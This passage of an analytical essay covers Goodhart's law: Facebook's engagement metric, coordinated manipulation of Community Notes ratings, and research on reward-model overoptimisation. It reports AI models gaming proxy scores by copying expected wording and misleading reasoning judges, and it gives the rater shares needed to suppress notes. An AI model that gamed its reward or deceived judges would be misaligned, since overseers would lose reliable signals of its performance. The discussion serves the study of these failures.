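Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing, though. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". Parties may like to blame an algorithm for attacks they would have made anyway, but some in Europe even admitted changing their policy positions to do better on the platform.

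Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices more prominent. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

The change did achieve some of its aims. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of emphasising reshares and comments outweighed these benefits.

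### What Facebook removed

The staff mainly targeted a component called "downstream MSI". It promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people would share or comment on it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

This repair relied on another imperfect measure, because a classifier had to decide which posts were civic. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, explains that the classifier missed many civic posts in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. It describes a planned month-long test in those countries, which would remove predicted downstream shares from the ranking of all content. The results would be judged by the effect on inflammatory posts and misinformation, as well as on MSI and sessions.

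Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed a wider removal to Zuckerberg in 2020. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Andy Stone, a spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That's true, but the internal memos made the narrower claim that the change had made Facebook angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company has a team to find and reduce the damage. He said of the 2021 change that the drawbacks of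 relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

Backstrom's answer describes a benign regress, in which a company repairs its measure as people learn to exploit it. But signs of trouble appeared within a year, the first partial repair took more than two years, and a broader one took more than three. Facebook's researchers had identified the problem well before then. The repairs were slow at least partly because the company judged them by their effect on the measure they were meant to fix.

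### Showing people less news

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations did not post less. Over the same period, reactions to 21 other pages, including those of restaurant chains and sports leagues, rose by 78%. Talaga and colleagues conclude that Facebook's algorithm was showing people less news. They had no direct record of what people saw, so they used reactions as a stand-in. The decline began to reverse around the time that Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped demoting civic content in early 2025.

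A feed with little news would score well on most measures of divisive content, like the policy of hiding political news in the four-policy example. The study doesn't show that Facebook was trying to improve any such score. Hagey and Horwitz link the company's earlier reduction in political content to user surveys and to criticism after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

Still, judging from the figures, removing politics is an easy way to improve a polarisation score. Reactions moved to other pages, so the platform may have lost little engagement, but readers probably learned less about public affairs. Low-quality outlets lost the most, which is a benefit, but high-quality ones lost a lot too.

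### Faking agreement on Community Notes

A bridging score is harder to game with sheer numbers, because a crowd of like-minded people can't push a post up unless they look like people who usually disagree. Two recent tests of Community Notes, X's system for adding notes to misleading posts, suggest that this protection is weaker than it sounds.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used past ratings to simulate coordinated manipulation of the algorithm's core. Fewer than ten extra ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, which X would not normally display, over the display threshold, or 7.0% under a more cautious assumption.

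These figures probably overstate the risk on X. The simulation left out X's other safeguards and the ratings that ordinary users would add once a note became visible. X has since deployed countermeasures. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes for xAI, so they had some interest in a reassuring result. But X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check such claims.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings. They found that bad-faith raters could suppress targeted helpful notes if they made up 5–20% of all raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, every published note was unhelpful. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But a company that trained its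 feed on a bridging score would also be training it on any distortions outsiders had introduced by faking or blocking agreement.

### Curves from the laboratory

We can't tell from Facebook's history exactly when optimising MSI began to do more harm than good, because nobody could observe the true harm at each step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this difficulty by using a large reward model in place of human judges and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

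They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the system had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the true score *R*, compared with the start, closely followed these formulas:

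**best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)**

**reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)**

Roughly, α is how much the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

For example, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. These values are only illustrative. A company that picks the best of several draft posts would then get these results:

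| Drafts to choose from | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The peak comes at *d* = α/(2β), which here is 2, or about 150 drafts. At 24 million drafts, the company would do no better than by publishing the first one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

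Larger reward models could be optimised further before the true score began to fall. Under reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α stayed about the same. In the drafts example, halving β would double the true score at the peak and move the peak from 150 drafts to 24 million. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing.

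The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some later methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results.

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between the ratings people give and what they want. That gap is likely to be large for polarisation.

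### Newer measurements

More recent work finds that optimisation doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that overstates every output by the same amount. The measure still ranks outputs perfectly, so optimising it does no damage. The paper also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that choose among a model's outputs. With these methods, the true score can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

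It also cites a case in which changing a model's instructions raised a proxy score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not improve its precision in finding defects, which was the goal. The score rose because the model had begun to copy the expected wording.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human judgment can support. Suppose a reward model learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, and the developers let the system move no more than a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point. The improvement in true score then grows roughly like this:

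**improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)**

If *K* is less than log *M*, the system has not yet used all the information the judges gave it. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the system has nothing more to learn from the judges, and further optimisation may do no more than exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues derived this from a simplified mathematical model and then tested the part about data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the judges, and much smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score each small model could reach. With the smallest reward model, log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

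This growth is very slow. If the improvement is exactly proportional to √log *M*, achieving twice the improvement of 1,000 comparisons takes a trillion comparisons. A company that plans to repair its polarisation measure by paying for more of the same ratings may therefore gain little. But the result assumes that nobody chooses the comparisons in light of earlier answers. A few hundred ratings of posts that use a newly discovered trick could well improve the measure more than a million ratings of ordinary posts.

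### Why rare errors matter most

Two measures can be equally accurate on ordinary posts but behave very differently under optimisation, depending on how often they make very large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that they hardly matter. A heavy-tailed distribution looks similar in the middle, but very large errors are much more common.

Suppose a post's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both are zero on average. A very high score could mean that the post is very good or that the error is very large, and the more likely explanation is whichever is less rare. This table gives the most likely true value of a post with a given score, using the bell curve and a standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

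| Score | Both follow bell curves | Heavy-tailed error | Heavy-tailed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 99.96 |

At a score of 2, the three cases look the same. As the company searches for higher scores, the posts it finds keep getting better if the true value has the heavier tail. If the error has the heavier tail, they get slightly better and then fall back towards average, because almost every extremely high score is due to an extremely large error.

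El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the earlier assumption, often false in practice, that this gap is independent of the goal. If the posts a classifier overrates most are also the most contemptuous, selecting for its mistakes leaves readers worse off than picking posts at random.

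The result also helps explain the laboratory curves. Gao and colleagues show that if the true score and the error both followed bell curves and were independent, the true score would never decline. It did decline, so the errors of their reward models must have either followed a different distribution or depended on the true score.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these theorems, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that developers can't know in advance whether a measure will fail. They would need to know the tail of its errors, which would require stating the true goal mathematically, and then they wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves so much out. Since nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation will make the measure fail, they argue for a limit on how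 far developers optimise such systems.

The claim about the default is a judgment, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Developers can sometimes notice that a measure has started to fail, even if they couldn't have predicted when it would. But tails are hard to check by sampling. If the classifier is badly wrong about one post in a million, a company that reviews 1,000 posts by hand will almost certainly not see such a post, while a system that searches many millions will find one.

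### The case for a good-enough measure

The strongest reply to the regress objection is that, although every measure fails if optimised hard enough, a company can get most of the benefit before that happens. The best-of-*n* formula supports this. Its curve is flat near the top, so going half the distance to the peak gives three-quarters of the gain. In the drafts example, choosing the best of six drafts would do about three-quarters as well as choosing the best of 150. The company doesn't need to know exactly where the peak is, because stopping far too early loses little of the gain.

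Defenders of good-enough measures and Maier and colleagues both recommend stopping early, but they disagree about whether a company can tell how early to stop. Developers often penalise a system for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and that it didn't improve the best true score available at any given distance from the starting point.

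The company can also combine measures. It could train several reward models and count an output as good only if they all rate it as good. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such combinations reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state that combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". As with rotation, combining works best when the measures make different mistakes, so the company could pair a classifier with surveys or complaints.

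A third approach is to make the measure harder to game. One of X's countermeasures recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking a random 1% of users would force an attacker to control 100 times as many accounts. The underlying score is as imperfect as before, but far fewer people can exploit it. Stricter checks can also hurt honest users by delaying useful notes.

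These methods also complement each other. Early stopping ends the search before the system finds rare tricks, and combining measures leaves fewer tricks that work. The measure then only has to be good enough for the pressure the company actually puts on it. Most measures that people rely on, such as exam results or company accounts, seem to stay useful because they meet this limited standard.

### When repairs converge

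If a company finds gaming, it can repair the measure and carry on. Suppose each repair removes half the harm gaming is causing, and new tricks then add some harm before the next repair.

| Harm added by new tricks | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each round | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 each round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 at first, doubling each round | 10 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | 11.3 |

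If new tricks add the same amount of harm in every round, the total levels off at that amount divided by the share of harm each repair removes. In the first row, the total approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the regress is benign even though it never ends. In the second row, repairs that remove the same share achieve nothing.

Repairs therefore converge only under certain conditions:

- The company can detect the harm that remains, using something other than the measure it is repairing.
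- It is willing to make the repair even if the old measure gets worse.
- Each repair removes a substantial share of the harm and doesn't reopen old loopholes.
- New tricks don't do more and more damage from one round to the next.
- No single trick does irreversible damage before the company can respond.

In the case of MSI, Facebook met the first condition, since its researchers used surveys and interviews to find the problem, but it often failed to meet the second. A laboratory can avoid that failure more easily because no revenue depends on its old reward model.

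Gao and colleagues also estimated what repeated repairs could achieve in training. Their formula predicts that dividing a fixed amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, and training a new reward model for each, raises the final true score by β*d* log *k*. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but it fits the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which most methods improved little after the third round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a later survey, also notes that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

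### More capable optimisers

The objector replies that the third row of the table is the realistic one, because a more capable system finds tricks that a weaker one could not, so the harm from new tricks grows over time. In that row the first two repairs appear to work. A company that looked only at those results would conclude that the regress was benign, and would probably trust its measure more just before it failed.

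Some evidence points against this. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. The true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation for both. Larger reward models were also harder to game, so a company could use each advance in AI to improve its measure as well as its feed. In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, gaming stayed at a steady level when a strong model was the judge, which roughly matches the long-run prediction in the first row of the table.

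But Gao and colleagues tested models of only two sizes, and neither was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can. Later models learned to mislead reasoning judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues also mention a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues (2026) in which an agent that optimises hard over a large enough range of outcomes causes, with high probability, a catastrophe, which no number of later repairs would make up for.

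A better judge also doesn't help much if it lacks information. Under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, the limit set by the number of comparisons applies to every system that learns from those comparisons, however capable. A more powerful optimiser can't extract more guidance about polarisation than people have provided, and only reaches the limit of that guidance sooner.

For diffuse harms, that guidance comes slowly, and new tricks can accumulate between surveys. The company can reduce this problem by training less between surveys, though it has no such control over publishers and political parties, and its feed will improve more slowly than its competitors'.
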